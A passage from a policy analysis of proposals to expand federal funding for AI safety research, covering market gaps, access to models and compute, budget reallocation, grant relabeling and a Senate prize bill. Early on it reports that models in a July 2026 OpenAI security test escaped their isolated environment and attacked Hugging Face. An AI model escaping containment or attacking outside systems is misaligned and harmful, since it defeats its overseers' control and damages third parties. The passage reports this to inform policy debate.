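Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that competition pushes companies toward more advanced models, while making those models dependable requires unusually difficult research. Philanthropists have tried to fill the gap, but the group considers their funding too limited. Its main example is OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that models in a security test had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is good evidence that leading developers can't yet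 contain their systems reliably, but weaker evidence about funding, because a company might spend heavily on a problem and still fail to solve it.

Companies do pay for some safety research. The Federation concedes in its memo that companies have good reason to fix failures that hurt profits, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad service or a self-driving car that crashes. They also need secure products to sell to regulated industries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) similarly finds that demand for safety and security varies with the customer.

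This limits the case for public money to problems that no customer will pay to solve. The memo lists likely gaps in basic research on unexpected abilities, defenses against foreign governments, and work on failures that arise when many agents interact and no one is clearly liable. On this reasoning, a federal grant to reduce ordinary chatbot errors would be a poor choice, even though it would raise the measured share under a broad definition of trustworthy AI.

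Public funding could also discourage private spending if companies let the government pay instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this needn't happen, because NIH funding increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. But biotechnology companies can patent a drug and charge for it. A finding about why language models fail might not bring in such income, so AI companies could respond differently.

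### Who has the models and the computers

A second objection is that an extra federal dollar could produce less in a university than inside an AI company. The companies own the most advanced models, and outsiders often cannot inspect the weights or training data. A university team might have an excellent idea for detecting deception but no suitable system to test it on.

Computing power presents a similar problem. Lawfare reports that the National AI Research Resource meets only a fraction of demand, and quotes a CNAS estimate that private companies invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar allocated to the resource. Academics don't need to match that spending, since many safety experiments use small models. But the ratio suggests that new grants that don't include computing power might be of limited use for studying the largest models.

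Under the proposal in the Federation's memo, companies would contribute access to models, computing credits and engineers, while the government would pay for researchers and administration. Federal money would then support more research, and the budget share would understate the resources devoted to it. But the research would depend on the companies, which could withdraw access to a model after researchers published an embarrassing result, or offer only their older models.

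The memo's intellectual property terms also weaken the spillover argument. Companies in the consortium would keep full commercial rights and get early access to results, and the government would get unlimited rights for its own purposes. These terms may persuade companies to join. But if members could keep a useful safety method from outside competitors, the public would be paying for research that doesn't benefit the whole industry. Open publication would fit the spillover argument better, except where a result would help attackers.

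### Taking the money from other research

Congress could add money for safety, or agencies could take it from other work. If every agency moved 5–10% of its FY2024 AI funding to safety, NIH would contribute $64–127 million, almost a third of the total. Much of that would come from medical research that uses AI as a tool, and patients might lose more from those cuts than they would gain from additional safety research.

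Agencies could spare medical research by taking the whole amount from NSF and the Defense Department, which have more experience with AI safety. Those two would then have to give up 12–24% of their combined AI funding instead of 5–10%. A cut that large would probably reduce capability research. Some supporters would welcome that, while others would consider it a threat to the country's position in AI.

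Agencies could also meet a fixed quota by relabeling grants, which is easy when grants have several aims. NSF's computing directorate, for example, could have raised its reported trustworthy share from about 12.5% to 18%, and so met an 18% quota, without funding any new projects, by counting secondary aims as well as main ones. On its FY2024 AI plan, this change would add about $19 million to the reported total.

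Applicants could respond in the same way, since a quota would give them another reason for the safetywashing that Ren and colleagues described.

Congress could make relabeling harder by settling the definition before setting a percentage, counting each grant only by its main aim, and having outsiders check a random sample of grants each year. It could also fund named research problems instead of setting a percentage. The Federation leans toward this approach in its memo, asking the White House science office and NSF to define priorities and publish a yearly survey of progress, which would draw attention to results as well as spending. However, officials would have to update the list of problems as AI systems changed.

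### The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act

One Senate bill, the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336), names specific research problems. It would have the Department of Homeland Security run at least one prize competition on interpretability and at least one on adversarial robustness. Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on December 3, 2025. Hassan's office, in *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, presents the bill as a way to strengthen national security by making AI systems more secure and reliable.

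The department would have 270 days after enactment to begin both competitions, and would have to consult NIST, NSF and others on their design. Judges of the interpretability competition would consider whether an entry advanced broadly applicable principles and helped people understand AI in high-risk uses. Contestants in the robustness competition would build capable models that could withstand attacks in at least one high-risk application. The department would report to Congress within 180 days of the end of the first competition, including on remaining gaps in both fields.

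The bill would authorize $10 million in total for FY2026 through FY2030, an average of $2 million a year, or about 0.05% of federal AI R&D in FY2024. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Prizes can prompt research worth more than the prize money, because losing contestants pay for their own work, but they favor teams that can afford the risk. The robustness prize would also be difficult to classify, since it would reward models that are both capable and hard to attack.

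Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill as a first step. On September 1, 2026, the bill was still with the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and had seen no action since its original referral, according to *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, a page on the legislation-tracking site PolicySoup. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
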